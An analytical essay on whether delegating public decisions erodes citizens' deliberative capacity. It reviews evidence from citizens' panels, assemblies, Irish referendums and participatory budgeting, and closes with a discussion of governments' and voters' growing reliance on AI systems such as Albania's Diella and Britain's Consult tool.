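The original panels each had 24 registered voters, whom the organisers selected almost at random, and met for five days. After a day of orientation, the members heard both campaigns on the second day, neutral witnesses of their own choosing on the third, and closing arguments on the fourth. They then began writing a page for voters, which they finished on the fifth day. The page lists key findings that most of the panel supports, then arguments for and against, and how the panel voted. The state prints it in the official pamphlet it mails to every household with a registered voter.

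One of the first panels considered a measure on mandatory minimum prison sentences, close to the subject Pettit wanted to take away from politicians. Public support for the measure was nearly 70% beforehand, and most of the panelists arrived undecided. After five days they opposed it by 21 votes to 3. In an online experiment, two thirds of voters who had not seen the panel's page supported the measure, compared with 40% of those who had read it. Reading the page did not make people more certain of their position, but it did make them more likely to think they needed further information.

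That last result suggests that readers were not just copying the panel, because people who had left the decision to the panel would have little use for more facts. It supports Lafont's view that voters can reconsider an emotional issue without a commission deciding it for them. But the measure passed that November with about 57% of the vote, so the page had less influence on the election than on the people researchers asked to read it.

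### Who learned from the page

Ársælsson and Gastil (2025), in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, combined survey experiments on 13 such panels, held between 2010 and 2018 in Oregon, Arizona, California, Colorado and Massachusetts. The 10,872 respondents were registered voters who intended to vote but had not yet voted, or seen either the page or the official voter guide. In the month before each election, the researchers randomly chose some of them to read the page. The others saw either the official guide or nothing.

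Everyone then judged whether factual claims about the measure were true or false and said how sure they were. A confident correct answer scored 2, an unsure correct answer 1 and "don't know" 0, while wrong answers scored −1 or −2. A voter who went from being confidently wrong to answering "don't know" gained two points, which seems right because false confidence does more harm than admitted ignorance. The experiments produced 67,120 scores on 82 claims, but most analyses used between 25,000 and 55,000 of those scores.

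Among white respondents, who made up most of the sample, the share who were confidently correct was about 10 percentage points higher for readers than for non-readers, so the average gain was probably close to that. The gain was about the same for men and women, for younger and older voters, for people with more and less education, and for people who followed politics rarely and constantly. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the same surveys, found that Democrats and Republicans gained equally.

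The exceptions were ethnicity and income. Asian, Black and Hispanic readers all learned from the page, but less than white readers did. Hispanic readers gained about 7 percentage points instead of 10, or about 30% less. Ársælsson and Gastil call such gaps small, but the standardised scale in their main analysis shrinks any difference that involves a small group. Households earning $40,000 to $80,000 gained slightly more than both poorer and richer ones, which is harder to interpret.

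The researchers tested two explanations for the ethnic gap. Asian, Black and Hispanic respondents had a little less faith in deliberation, but adjusting for this did not close the gap, and they had initially known as much as white respondents. The pages may have reflected the concerns of the mostly white panels that wrote them. About three quarters of Oregon's residents are white, so a panel of 20 to 24 people might include only one or two members of any minority. Panels have about as many women as men, and women and men learn equally, which fits this idea. But readers could not see who had been on the panel, so the explanation remains a guess.

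These experiments provide the best evidence that an assembly can improve what outsiders know, but the test was easy. People judged claims taken from the page soon after reading it. Nobody checked what they remembered on election day or whether they could use it. A harder test would show readers and non-readers a misleading campaign advertisement and ask them what was wrong with it. The panels also dealt mostly with technical questions, and observers of the early panels thought they were weakest at handling the values at stake.

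In a real election, people also have to open the pamphlet. If a third of voters read the page, a ten-point gain among readers becomes about three points across the electorate. People who don't follow politics learned as much as others when researchers showed them the page, but they may be the least likely to find it on their own. Still, the page takes only a few minutes to read, and people who would never put $60 worth of effort into studying a ballot measure might put in one or two dollars' worth.

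### Telling people who the members were

In 2022 the government of Luxembourg asked an assembly of 60 residents, with 40 substitutes, to propose further measures against climate change. In *Fair Enough?*, Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2024) tested whether the wider public's willingness to accept the assembly's recommendations depended on who its members were. They surveyed 2,250 people while the assembly was still meeting. Everyone read a short description of the assembly. Six groups of about 300 to 350 people each then read one true fact about its members, and a seventh group read nothing more.

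The one reassuring fact was that 53% of members had only Luxembourg nationality, the same share as in the population. The other five each showed that the assembly was unrepresentative in some way. For example, 43% of members found politics very interesting, compared with 24% of the public. Similarly, 77% of members put protecting the environment ahead of jobs and growth, while 51% of the public put the economy first.

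None of these facts clearly changed people's willingness to accept the recommendations overall. On a scale from 0 to 10, average acceptance was 6.2 among people given no fact and 6.3 among those given the reassuring one. Among people who had been neutral or doubtful about accepting such recommendations a few months earlier, the reassuring fact raised acceptance from 5.9 to 6.4. Among those who had been in favour, acceptance fell when they learned that the assembly had too few people with less education, too many government supporters or too many people with pro-climate views. These four results came from twelve comparisons, and none would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that number. They are plausible but need repeating.

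The assembly had not yet made any recommendations, so people were saying whether they would accept proposals nobody had seen. That comes close to measuring how willing they were to defer blindly, and on average they leaned slightly towards doing so. Some of their reactions were sensible, though. People who were sceptical about climate policy but had supported the assembly became less willing to accept its proposals when they learned how many members held pro-climate views, which gave them a reason to expect decisions they would dislike.

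The study measured acceptance and did not test whether anyone understood climate policy better. About 70% of respondents had heard of the assembly, but on average they answered only one of three factual questions about it correctly. These figures may overstate what the public knew, because the company that ran the survey had also recruited the assembly's members.

The review by People Powered also reports "consistent evidence" that people outside an assembly who learn about it come to trust government and their fellow citizens more. They also become more willing to take part in politics and to consider other views. Willingness to take part is closer to deliberative capacity than trust is, but people who say they are willing do not always take part. The review's summary lists gains in knowledge only for assembly members. All its findings about outsiders concern people who have learned about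 an assembly, and many people never learn about one. People Powered later warned that the benefits of assemblies "aren't automatic".

### Ireland's referendums

Supporters of assemblies mention Ireland most often. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended allowing same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters agreed in a 2015 referendum. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair later recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters chose to remove it in 2018.

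These results show that voters accepted what the two bodies had proposed, but not that the bodies helped them understand the issues better. Voters may have trusted the members, learned from the campaigns, or already held the same opinions, since Irish attitudes to both questions had been changing for years. Asking voters whether they had heard of an assembly would not settle this either, because those who had were probably already following the news and would have known more anyway. The Luxembourg survey also shows that people who say they have heard of an assembly may know little about it.

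Ársælsson and Gastil cite a 2020 study by Jane Suiter and colleagues as evidence that a process similar to Oregon's can raise policy knowledge in Ireland. This suggests that a written summary can work outside America, but it does not show how much voters learned from the assemblies before the two famous referendums. Ireland holds referendums often enough for researchers to make a better comparison. They could ask voters factual questions about each proposal and compare the answers in referendums that followed an assembly with those in referendums that did not, allowing for campaign spending and media coverage.

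Such a study should include referendums that failed. In March 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments, on the family and on care, that were based on another assembly's recommendations but reworded by the government. A voter who compared the assembly's report with the government's text and voted no because of the difference would have understood the question better than many who voted yes in 2015 and 2018, yet a measure of acceptance would count the result as a failure.

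## Participatory budgeting

In participatory budgeting, residents propose ways to spend part of a public budget, discuss the proposals and vote on them, and the government normally promises to carry out the winners. Officials thus hand some of their own decisions to the public, which is roughly the opposite of delegating them to experts. Any resident can usually take part, whereas a citizens' assembly has only a few dozen members, who discuss an issue for days. If making decisions builds deliberative capacity, participatory budgeting ought to build it in far more people than an assembly can. But cities use the name for very different processes, some of which involve hardly any discussion.

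### From neighbourhood meetings to online votes

Participatory budgeting began in 1989 in Porto Alegre, Brazil, four years after military rule ended and soon after the left-wing Workers' Party won the city's elections. As McDonough (2026) explains in *Participatory Budgeting in Europe*, local government had favoured wealthy areas, while slums covered a third of the city. The party wanted people in poor neighbourhoods to help decide where the money went.

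Each year residents met in neighbourhood assemblies, argued about what their area needed and elected delegates. The delegates took these demands to officials, who worked out what each project would cost and whether the city could build it. Residents' representatives then bargained over the list of projects and voted on it, and the city carried out the projects. A resident who wanted a paved street had to listen to people from another district who wanted a sewer, and both had reason to find out what streets and sewers cost. By the early 2000s more than 140 Brazilian municipalities had adopted the model, according to *Generative AI as a catalyst for democratic Innovation* (2025), though in some of them few of the poorest residents took part.

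Hagelskamp and Schleifer, in *Shifting Priorities*, describe four phases in the American version: residents suggest ideas, develop some of them into proposals, vote, and then monitor what the government does. European versions usually involve less discussion. Residents submit ideas, officials check their eligibility, everyone votes, and the city carries out the winning projects. McDonough calls these votes "small local plebiscites". In Romania the whole process typically runs on a software platform (*CEE e|Dem and e|Gov Days 2020*, 2020), so a resident can propose a playground and vote for it without talking to anyone.

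South Dublin's version, which started in 2017, offers €300,000 to a different part of the county each year, about 1% of the area's annual budget. Residents have submitted 1,125 ideas, of which 126 reached the ballot and 62 won. Officials therefore screened out most ideas before anyone voted. A resident whose idea they reject can learn something about public spending, but only if somebody explains the reason.

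The small sums also give residents little financial incentive to learn about the projects. In New York, council members typically offer about $1 million per district, according to bpb's *Does participatory budgeting alter public spending*. A district has roughly 165,000 residents, so each person's share is about $6, which is too little to motivate anyone to study road engineering. People who take part presumably do so because they care about their school or street, or enjoy it. That motive can fade. São Paulo's online process drew 43,000 votes in 2021 and only 6,070 in 2025, in a city of more than 11 million people (*Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities*, 2025).

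### Did New Yorkers vote more afterwards?

The best-known evidence that participatory budgeting changes participants comes from New York. *Testing the Participation Hypothesis* (Carlson, Reynolds and Johnson, 2023) linked participants to their official voting records and matched them with similar voters in council districts that had not offered the process. Taking part seemed to raise the probability of voting in regular elections by 8.4 percentage points on average. The increase was larger among young, poorer, less educated and Black voters, and among people who belonged to a racial minority in their neighbourhood.

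The difference in turnout was greatest in local elections, where fewer people vote to begin with. Signal Cleveland's *Issue 38 debaters used the same study to prove points* reported a difference of 22 points for Black voters and 15 for white voters. These effects are very large for filling in a ballot about park benches and school computers, which takes minutes. Criminal jury service takes days and raised voting among infrequent voters by only about 4 to 7 points.

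Matching may explain part of this. Carlson and colleagues used coarsened exact matching, which sorts each recorded characteristic into broad bands, such as ages 18 to 29, and compares only people who fall into the same bands. This removes recorded differences but not unrecorded ones, such as a growing interest in local affairs, a child who has just started school, or a friend in a tenants' group who takes people along to every kind of vote.

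Even a small hidden difference between participants and the people matched with them could make participatory budgeting appear to raise turnout. Suppose turnout is 30 percentage points higher among people who have recently become interested in local affairs than among others with the same records. If 40% of participants have this new interest, compared with 12% of the people matched with them, participants' turnout will be 8.4 points higher even if the process has no effect on anyone.

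The larger effects among people who seldom vote have the same weakness. Regular voters who take part in participatory budgeting are behaving as usual, but someone who has skipped most elections may take part because something in their life has already changed. The estimate could therefore be most inflated for the groups in which it is largest.

The study also covered only registered voters. According to *Towards a “PB+”*, a memo on New York's process, nearly a quarter of participants said they could not vote in regular elections. OIDP's *A Research and Evaluation Report on Participatory Budgeting in New York City* found that 28% of those who voted on projects in one year were born outside the United States and 30% had household incomes of $25,000 or less. The process evidently reaches people left out of regular elections, and voting records can't show how it affects many of them.

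An experiment could settle the question about turnout. In Brazil, a campaign of text messages and emails raised participation in a budget vote by 4.7 percentage points, according to *How Participatory Budgeting Can Strengthen Civil Society & Political Participation*, a review for practitioners. Researchers could send similar messages to a random half of a city's voters and check everyone's voting records after the next regular election. If participation really raises turnout by 8.4 points, the messages should raise it by about 0.4 points (4.7% of 8.4). Detecting a change that small would take roughly half a million people, which is feasible in a city the size of New York.

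### Turnout in whole districts

If participatory budgeting makes participants vote more, turnout should rise a little wherever it is introduced. Johnson's dissertation, *Engaging Democracy* (2017), compared 24 New York council districts over seven elections and estimated that adopting participatory budgeting would raise turnout to 31.3% in a district where it had been 30%. The result was statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and it was no longer significant when Johnson added districts in California, London and Edinburgh.

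The 1.3-point increase in district turnout is also suspiciously large. Fewer than 4% of a district's registered voters generally took part. If each became 8.4 points more likely to vote, district turnout would rise by only about a third of a point. Participants may have persuaded their neighbours to vote, but it is at least as likely that the districts that adopted the process had energetic council members or community groups and would have seen higher turnout anyway.

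Later research has mostly found no clear effect on elections. Pavel (2026), in *Participatory Budgeting and Electoral Outcomes in North American Cities*, a dissertation at Loyola University Chicago, studied local elections in Chicago, New York and Montreal between 2000 and 2023 and found that neither having participatory budgeting nor the level of participation in it affected turnout or incumbents' chances of re-election. In Romania's 2024 local elections, places with participatory budgeting had slightly higher turnout after adjusting for turnout at the previous election, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ivan, Constantinescu and Bădescu (2025), in *Examining Voter Turnout*, suggest that people don't notice participatory budgeting in Romania because the projects achieve too little and local authorities are not involved enough.

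In the Czech Republic, *Does Participatory Budgeting Bolster Voter Turnout in Elections?* (2019) found a significant link between participatory budgeting and turnout only in the districts of Prague. The practitioners' review that describes the Brazilian text messages reports a 3-point rise in Prague but does not mention that the study found no clear link elsewhere.

These null results don't refute the New York study, because most comparisons of districts can't detect a difference as small as a third of a point. But they make it unlikely that a small annual vote on local projects brings many other residents to the polls. Turnout is also a poor measure of deliberative capacity here, as it was in cities run by appointed managers.

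Johnson also looked at how people in two Californian cities wrote about politics. Vallejo left bankruptcy in 2012 and started participatory budgeting the same year, while Stockton left bankruptcy in 2015 without it. Readers classified about 1,000 newspaper articles by whether they made public involvement seem worthwhile or pointless, and software used their judgments to classify the rest. The balance shifted toward worthwhile in Vallejo and toward pointless in Stockton. This measure is closer than turnout to what Tocqueville and Mill had in mind, but with only two cities, Johnson could not separate the effect of participatory budgeting from that of Vallejo's recovery.

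### A random trial in Chengdu

A trial in Chengdu, a Chinese city of more than 20 million people, avoided the self-selection that affects the New York study. In *A large-scale field experiment on participatory decision-making in China* (2024), Wu, Mai and colleagues describe how they sorted 349 urban and rural communities into similar pairs. They randomly chose one community in each pair to start participatory budgeting in the first half of 2021, and the other started later that year.

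Residents in the communities that started first could propose projects, join discussion groups and vote on how to spend community funds. They could also call in a "local expert", such as a construction worker to judge a plan for a village road. About six months after the start, interviewers questioned 7,851 residents in 19 of these communities and 20 that were not yet due to start. They interviewed a cross-section of residents, whether or not they had taken part, so differences in who chose to participate could not distort the comparison.

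The table shows how many more residents, in percentage points, said they had done each of nine things. Where the range includes zero, the difference could be due to chance.

| Activity | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | +12.2 | 9.2 to 15.2 |
| Donated money or goods | +10.7 | 7.1 to 14.3 |
| Voted in a neighbourhood committee election | +7.0 | 3.7 to 10.3 |
| Expressed views through the media | +5.6 | 3.6 to 7.6 |
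| Attended or followed policy meetings | +4.7 | 2.1 to 7.3 |
| Donated blood | +2.7 | −0.5 to 5.8 |
| Expressed views to government or officials | +2.2 | −0.4 to 4.8 |
| Joined an authorised march or demonstration | +1.9 | 0.6 to 3.2 |
| Petitioned | −0.2 | −1.1 to 0.8 |

In total, residents of the early communities reported about half an activity more, on top of an average of 1.6. Attitudes differed less. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with the country's policies averaged 4.9 in the early communities and 4.8 in the others, and belief that government listens to people like them averaged 4.0 and 3.7. Residents of the early communities also thought the central government needed somewhat more improvement (1.8 against 1.6 on a four-point scale), but they did not think this about local government.

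The reported changes in behaviour are hard to reconcile with the number of people who took part. The local partner estimated that at least 20% of residents had used the project's phone app. In the waiting communities, about 21% of people said they volunteered. If only that 20% of residents had changed, volunteering among them would have had to rise from 21% to about 82% to produce the average increase. Many more people may have attended meetings in person, for which there are no figures, or participants may have drawn in their neighbours. Alternatively, after months of hearing that good residents take part, people in the early communities may have become readier to tell an interviewer that they did. Random assignment does not rule this out, and Wu and colleagues say that future work should observe what people actually do.

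The trial cannot show lasting effects either, because the waiting communities started about six months later, which ended the comparison.

Even if every answer was accurate, "civic engagement" means something different in Chengdu than in New York. The Communist Party does not let rivals compete for national power, so residents who want a better central government cannot vote for an alternative. Wu and colleagues asked 200 other people how risky each activity was. Petitioning ranked as the riskiest and did not increase, while volunteering ranked as the safest and increased most. Expressing views through the media is an exception, since people rated it the second riskiest. Giving money or blood does not require anyone to weigh a public question.

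Wu and colleagues interpret the demand for a better central government as a possible step towards holding it to account. A policy summary in *Bulletin 14th Issue* (2025) from HKUST, where one of the researchers works, puts more weight on satisfaction and concludes that participatory budgeting "strengthens regime legitimacy". Both interpretations could be true. Chengdu's residents gained some local self-government, but without the free press and open discussion that Mill thought citizens under a despot would also need. The residents report more activity, but nobody tested whether they understood public affairs any better.

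### Distrust of politicians, among participants and others

Participatory budgeting brings residents into contact with officials, which might change what they think of government. Theuwis and Kindt (2024), in *Through the looking glass*, surveyed 71 participants in four Dutch budgets, in Duiven, Maastricht and two parts of Amsterdam. In these budgets, residents first choose themes, then discuss and vote on how to divide the money among those themes. Later, people propose projects and the area's residents vote on them. The surveys took place before the first meeting and after the second, so they cover the discussion but not the public vote on projects.

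Participants rated their agreement with six populist statements on a five-point scale, including that elected officials talk too much and that compromise means selling out one's principles. The average barely changed, from 3.10 to 3.07. But among the 20 most populist participants it fell from 3.92 to 3.58, while the other 51 showed no clear change.

Theuwis and Kindt conclude that the experience made the most populist participants less populist. It may have, but people who score unusually high one day tend to score closer to average the next time anyway. The two groups began 1.14 points apart and ended 0.71 apart. The gap would have narrowed this much without any effect if a little over a third of it had come from how people happened to answer on the first day. Theuwis and Kindt checked for this and found that higher initial scores predicted larger falls, but chance fluctuation would produce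 the same pattern. Ruling it out would require a comparison group that answered the same questions twice, which the study lacked. Its participants were also older, better educated and more interested in politics than most Dutch people.

Most residents never take part, so what they hear about the process may matter more than what happens at the meetings. In *Does Citizen Participation in Budget Allocation Pay?*, Ardanaz, Otálvaro-Ramírez and Scartascini (2022) randomly assigned more than 1,500 people in Buenos Aires to three groups. The first read a description of the city's participatory budget, the second read the same description plus how many people had voted and what the city had approved, and the third read nothing about it. The detailed version raised the share who considered the city government trustworthy by four percentage points and improved opinions of its honesty. The short description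 had neither effect, although it made people more willing to believe that politicians keep their promises.

Neither text changed people's views on whether the government listens to the population or whether neighbours should decide on public policies. Both made people less likely to agree that the city spends its budget appropriately. They may have thought the participatory budget was a waste, or started to wonder about the other 99% of the city's investment budget, which officials control. The second reaction would be a small sign of critical thought, but Ardanaz and colleagues could not tell which reaction people had. The experiment did not require people to think about a spending decision themselves.

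### What participants say they learned

Supporters often call participatory budgeting a "school of democracy", and the evidence for this comes largely from Latin America. *How Participatory Budgeting Can Support Education and Learning* (Falck, Schugurensky and colleagues, 2021) reviewed research from nine countries. In Porto Alegre and in Rosario, Argentina, participants reported knowing much more than before about politics, citizens' rights and the needs of other parts of the city. They had toured neighbourhoods and learned how city hall allocates money. They also described practical skills, such as interpreting official documents, ranking priorities, drafting proposals and checking what officials had done.

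These skills are much closer to deliberative capacity than turnout is. Someone who can read a municipal budget and explain why a clinic should come before a road can use that ability on other public questions. Referendum voters and assembly members seem to have learned mainly about the issue they were deciding, while participants in Porto Alegre and Rosario learned something more general, if the accounts from those cities are right.

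However, much of the evidence is participants' own accounts of what they learned. Someone who has given up dozens of evenings to budget meetings has a motive to believe they were worthwhile, and those who learned nothing may have dropped out before a researcher arrived. People can also feel better informed without being so, as some members of the Kingston assembly did. Even so, the accounts are more convincing than a high score on a satisfaction survey because they are specific. For example, if a participant says which office to phone about a blocked drain, a researcher could check whether that is correct.

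Peru provides evidence on a larger scale. Since 2003, the law has required local governments to consult residents on part of their infrastructure budgets, and about 8% of adults have attended at least one meeting. In *The Quiet Power of Participatory Democracy*, McNulty and Abbott (2026) report that people who take part are more likely to petition an official or go to a town hall meeting. McNulty met a woman who began tracking her local government's spending after attending, and who occasionally uncovered and reported attempts at corruption.

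Participants in Peru's participatory budgeting are disproportionately men, graduates and people who were already active, so some of them would have petitioned officials anyway. Many meetings involve little deliberation. Male municipal officials dominated several that McNulty watched around Lima in 2017, and one Peruvian specialist called such workshops "merely expositive", meaning that officials present and residents listen. People can learn facts about a budget this way, but they get no practice in arguing about it.

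Researchers could use the decline of participatory budgeting in Brazil to test the erosion claim more directly than any of this research does, though nobody seems to have tried. When a city drops the process, the decisions go back to officials. Researchers could ask former participants to assess an unfamiliar city budget, then repeat the exercise a few years later and compare them with participants in cities that kept the process. If the first group fell behind, it would be evidence that people lose the skill when they stop making the decisions.

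### Which stages of the cycle teach people something

The stage between suggesting an idea and voting on it probably teaches participants the most. A resident who turns "make the crossing safer" into a proposal has to find out who owns the road, what a traffic light costs and what else the money could buy. Falck and colleagues report that people who took on roles such as delegate changed more than those who were less involved. People who participated longer and more intensively also knew more about government, and those with little political experience tended to learn the most. Delegates choose the role, though, so the same self-selection arises as in assemblies. Where more people want to be delegates than there are places, a city could draw lots and compare those who were selected with those who were not.

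Differences between places support the same conclusion. Johnson interviewed 100 participants and officials in New York, Vallejo, Edinburgh and London. In the two American cities, where residents worked on proposals for months, people formed new working relationships with one another and with officials. In Edinburgh they did so only with one another, and in London's Tower Hamlets neither kind of relationship changed much. Tower Hamlets also ran underfunded and understaffed ward forums, which appeared to leave people less interested in taking part than before.

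South Dublin's nearest equivalent to this stage is a series of workshops, where a facilitator and community workers help residents improve their ideas and sometimes bring together groups that want similar things. Council staff told McDonough that groups who met this way later worked together on other projects. The staff are not neutral, since they run the programme, but they also complained about it freely. They said that many residents don't know which services the council provides, and that a workshop is one of the few places where someone would tell them.

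The vote by itself gives people less to learn from. Choosing between a bike rack and a mural requires no knowledge of what else the council could have bought, and each resident can back the project nearest home. A vote may still be necessary to get people into the earlier stages, since few would spend months on a proposal that officials were free to ignore. Gherghina, Tap and Traistaru found in *Feeling excluded?* that many residents of Cluj-Napoca, Romania, may have stayed away because they saw the process as a weak way of making decisions.

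Poor delivery of winning projects can undo what the earlier stages achieve. South Dublin promises to finish winning projects within a year, but some have taken several, and staff said the delays damaged the trust that community workers had spent years building. In Mexico City, according to the practitioners' review, local authorities presented their own ideas as citizens' proposals while residents' winning projects went unbuilt. Residents who follow this closely learn how their government works, but what they learn is unlikely to encourage them to take part again the next year.

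## AI systems that take over public decisions

A government can delegate tasks to an AI system much as it delegates interest rates to a central bank. Software can summarise asylum interviews, draft rules, group the replies to a public consultation or score bids for a contract. Citizens can also delegate their own political judgment, by asking a chatbot how to vote or letting an AI agent argue for them at a public meeting. Expert bodies take on work for governments but don't make citizens' political judgments for them. When the Bank of England sets interest rates, voters still have to decide whether to re-elect the government, and borrowers who think rates are too high still have to work out why.

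Relying on AI could erode citizens' deliberative capacity across more subjects than delegating to an expert body would. People who stop thinking about monetary policy because a committee handles it still practice deliberating when they argue about schools and taxes. A voter who asks a chatbot what to think about interest rates will probably ask it about schools too, and so get less of that practice.

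### What governments were using in late 2026

The best-known case is Albania's virtual minister, an AI avatar named Diella. Prime Minister Edi Rama announced it in September 2025 and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". DW reported that the president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella. The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

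More than a year later, Diella does not seem to have awarded a contract. In November 2026 Rama said the government was ready to start building its new procurement system, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, published by the government's Media and Information Agency. Under the plan, Diella would pull companies' records from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to collect certificates. It would also help with technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids.

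The government says that people will still make the decisions. But that same month, Rama told a forum in Paris that the aim was procurement done entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *“IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi*. *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) reports that a second assistant, Gjoni, is due to join Diella soon.

The decree at least makes clear to Albanians whom to blame, whereas many voters don't know this about their central bank. The promise of incorruptible tenders is less helpful because it suggests that nobody needs to monitor them. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) gives a reason to do so, reporting that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders. Diella's own development was not among those tenders, and nobody had been indicted by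 August. Citizens could track simple figures, such as the share of contracts that draw only one bid, to see whether they change once AI is introduced. Rama said that 23% of Albanian contracts in 2025 drew only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union.

Consult, a British government AI tool, finds the main themes in replies to a public consultation and sorts each reply under them. It was first used live on a Scottish Government consultation with about 2,000 replies, which officials also read themselves. The department behind the tool said that its results matched the officials' "the majority of the time", and that the differences hardly affected the ranking of themes (PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025)).

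The government later used Consult on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. Horton (2025), in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*, reports that the tool grouped thousands of written answers in about two hours, and that the review informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the expert body that regulates the industry. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimates in *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that Consult could save 75,000 days of analysis a year across 500 consultations. According to the government's notice *Consult* (2026), teams still had to join a waiting list in July 2026, with a full rollout planned for 2027.

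Consult influences which arguments a minister sees as themes and which as stray remarks, though it doesn't decide policy. In a count of themes, one engineer's technical objection may go unnoticed among 50,000 replies, even if it is worth more than thousands of the others.

The way officials set up such a tool also affects the evidence. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Turobov and Coyle (2026) tried four ways of having AI read 63 United Nations documents and found no technical criterion for choosing between them. Someone therefore has to make that choice, and few respondents will ever know who did. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reported that English councils that piloted a similar tool for local planning found it useful for large volumes of replies but "not a replacement for officer expertise".

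The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses AI in asylum cases, where much more is at stake for each person. Since April 2026, a tool has summarised asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), which draws on documents obtained by the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the Home Office checked (22%) failed. The failure rate doesn't show how many decisions were wrong, since officials can go back to the transcript. Claimants may correct the transcript, but the ministry doesn't tell them about the summary or let them see it.

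### How an AI system differs from an expert body

The table compares a typical central bank or regulator with a typical government use of AI. Some of the differences come from how governments have chosen to use AI, and a law could change those differences.

| | Expert body | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Usually one field, set by statute | One general model can serve every department |
| Speed | Weeks or months per decision | Seconds or hours |
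| Published reasons | Often a legal duty | Up to the department, though a model can write an explanation on request |
| Terms | Members' terms end on known dates | The department or supplier can change the model at any time |
| Rival experts | Academics, former officials and industry can object | Outsiders often cannot inspect the system |
| People who could take over | Staff, and specialists outside | Possibly fewer each year, if officials stop doing the work |

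The range of decisions that AI takes over matters most for the erosion claim. Evidence from referendums and assemblies suggests that when a decision is delegated, citizens lose their knowledge of its subject. If so, a government that uses AI for a hundred decisions could cause citizens to lose their knowledge of a hundred subjects.

Officials, rather than citizens, used to do much of the work that AI tools now do, such as sorting consultation replies and summarising interviews, so it is officials who directly lose practice. Citizens lose out later if nobody in the department can explain a decision or run the process without the tool.

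Faster rulemaking strains public attention even if the law protects the time for comment. The Federal Trade Commission took 15 months to get from its proposed ban on non-compete clauses to the final rule, and opponents and supporters used that time to organise. An agency that can draft a rule in an afternoon with AI may still have to wait 60 days for comments, but it can open many more consultations at once, and newspapers and campaign groups would have to skip most of them.

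Citizens also need time to learn how a decision-maker behaves. In Dziuda and Pflueger's model, voters can interpret the unemployment rate only if they know how strict the central bank is, and that knowledge stays useful for years because the bank's mandate rarely changes. Knowledge of how an AI system treats planning objections could become outdated with the system's next version. Governments could keep the same version for a set period and hold a public review before renewing it, much as Downey wants Congress to re-charter the Federal Reserve.

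The finding that delegation confuses people about who is responsible should also apply to AI systems, and the confusion is probably greater. People can know who sets British interest rates by learning a single fact about a famous institution. Nobody could learn the equivalent for every AI tool in government, especially since Illingworth found neither of the Home Office's two asylum tools on the public register of government algorithms.

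The fall in turnout after American cities appointed managers is poor evidence about the effects of AI, because a consultation tool doesn't tighten registration rules or weaken party organisations. The research on central banks and votes also applies poorly to AI, because it depends on voters noticing inflation and jobs, and few people notice how a department sorted its post.

### When citizens hand over their own judgment

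A chatbot can change the result of the earlier formula for the value of an informed vote. Studying an issue for three hours took $60 worth of a voter's time, and the vote's direct effect was worth about 10 cents to that voter. If duty and interest add another $20, studying leaves the voter $39.90 worse off. Questioning a chatbot for 15 minutes takes $5 worth of time and leaves the voter $15.10 better off. AI could therefore make learning worthwhile for many people who would never have studied a policy by themselves.

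But asking the chatbot whom to vote for takes three minutes and costs $1, for a gain of $19.10. If the voter cares only about casting a good vote, and the chatbot's answer is as good as their own would have been, copying it is the better choice. Questioning the chatbot is better only if more than $4 of the $20 comes from understanding the issue. Whether the chatbot informs voters or replaces their judgment can therefore depend on why they take part in politics.

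In 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs international surveys on AI, asked 1,103 people from 69 countries how they would most like their community to make decisions. An AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide was the choice of 49.7%. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, fewer than the 8.4% who wanted another person to do so.

The table shows answers to other questions about specific uses.

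| Use of AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Would be more likely to take part if AI sent a report on how a decision affects their household | 77.2% |
| AI should look for common ground whenever that might be useful | 38.0% |
| Would prefer AI applying existing rules quickly to a longer meeting in person | 33.0% |
| Comfortable with AI generating their arguments | 30.6% |
| Comfortable with AI representing their arguments | 26.6% |
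| Would base new policy on common ground that AI identified | 13.5% |
| Comfortable with AI attending a meeting in their place | 9.5% |

People's reluctance to let AI decide comes only partly from doubts about the quality of its decisions. In the same survey, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. When told to assume that AI was more accurate than people, 65.8% still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. Many respondents seem to think that the people affected by a decision should make it, even if AI would make a better one.

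These answers may not predict behaviour. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited participants online, and 67% of them were under 35, so they were probably more willing than most people to accept help from AI. People who sincerely want help understanding an issue may also take the quick answer when they are busy. Better information won't solve the whole problem, because 48.7% said a main reason they stay out of community decisions is that their view would change nothing.

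### Three arguments for a wider loss

The philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that decisions by algorithm can be illegitimate even when they are good. He adapted David Estlund's argument about rule by experts. If some decisions are better than others regardless of who makes them, and one group can reliably identify the better ones, it seems that this group should decide. Danaher thought algorithms would increasingly take the place of that group, and that people often could not understand how they worked. The public would then have to live under decisions it could neither take part in nor understand.

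Danaher considered two responses to these algorithms. People could resist them, which would mean giving up better decisions, or accommodate them, for instance by requiring human review or using AI of their own to keep up. He doubted that either response would work without sacrificing other things we value.

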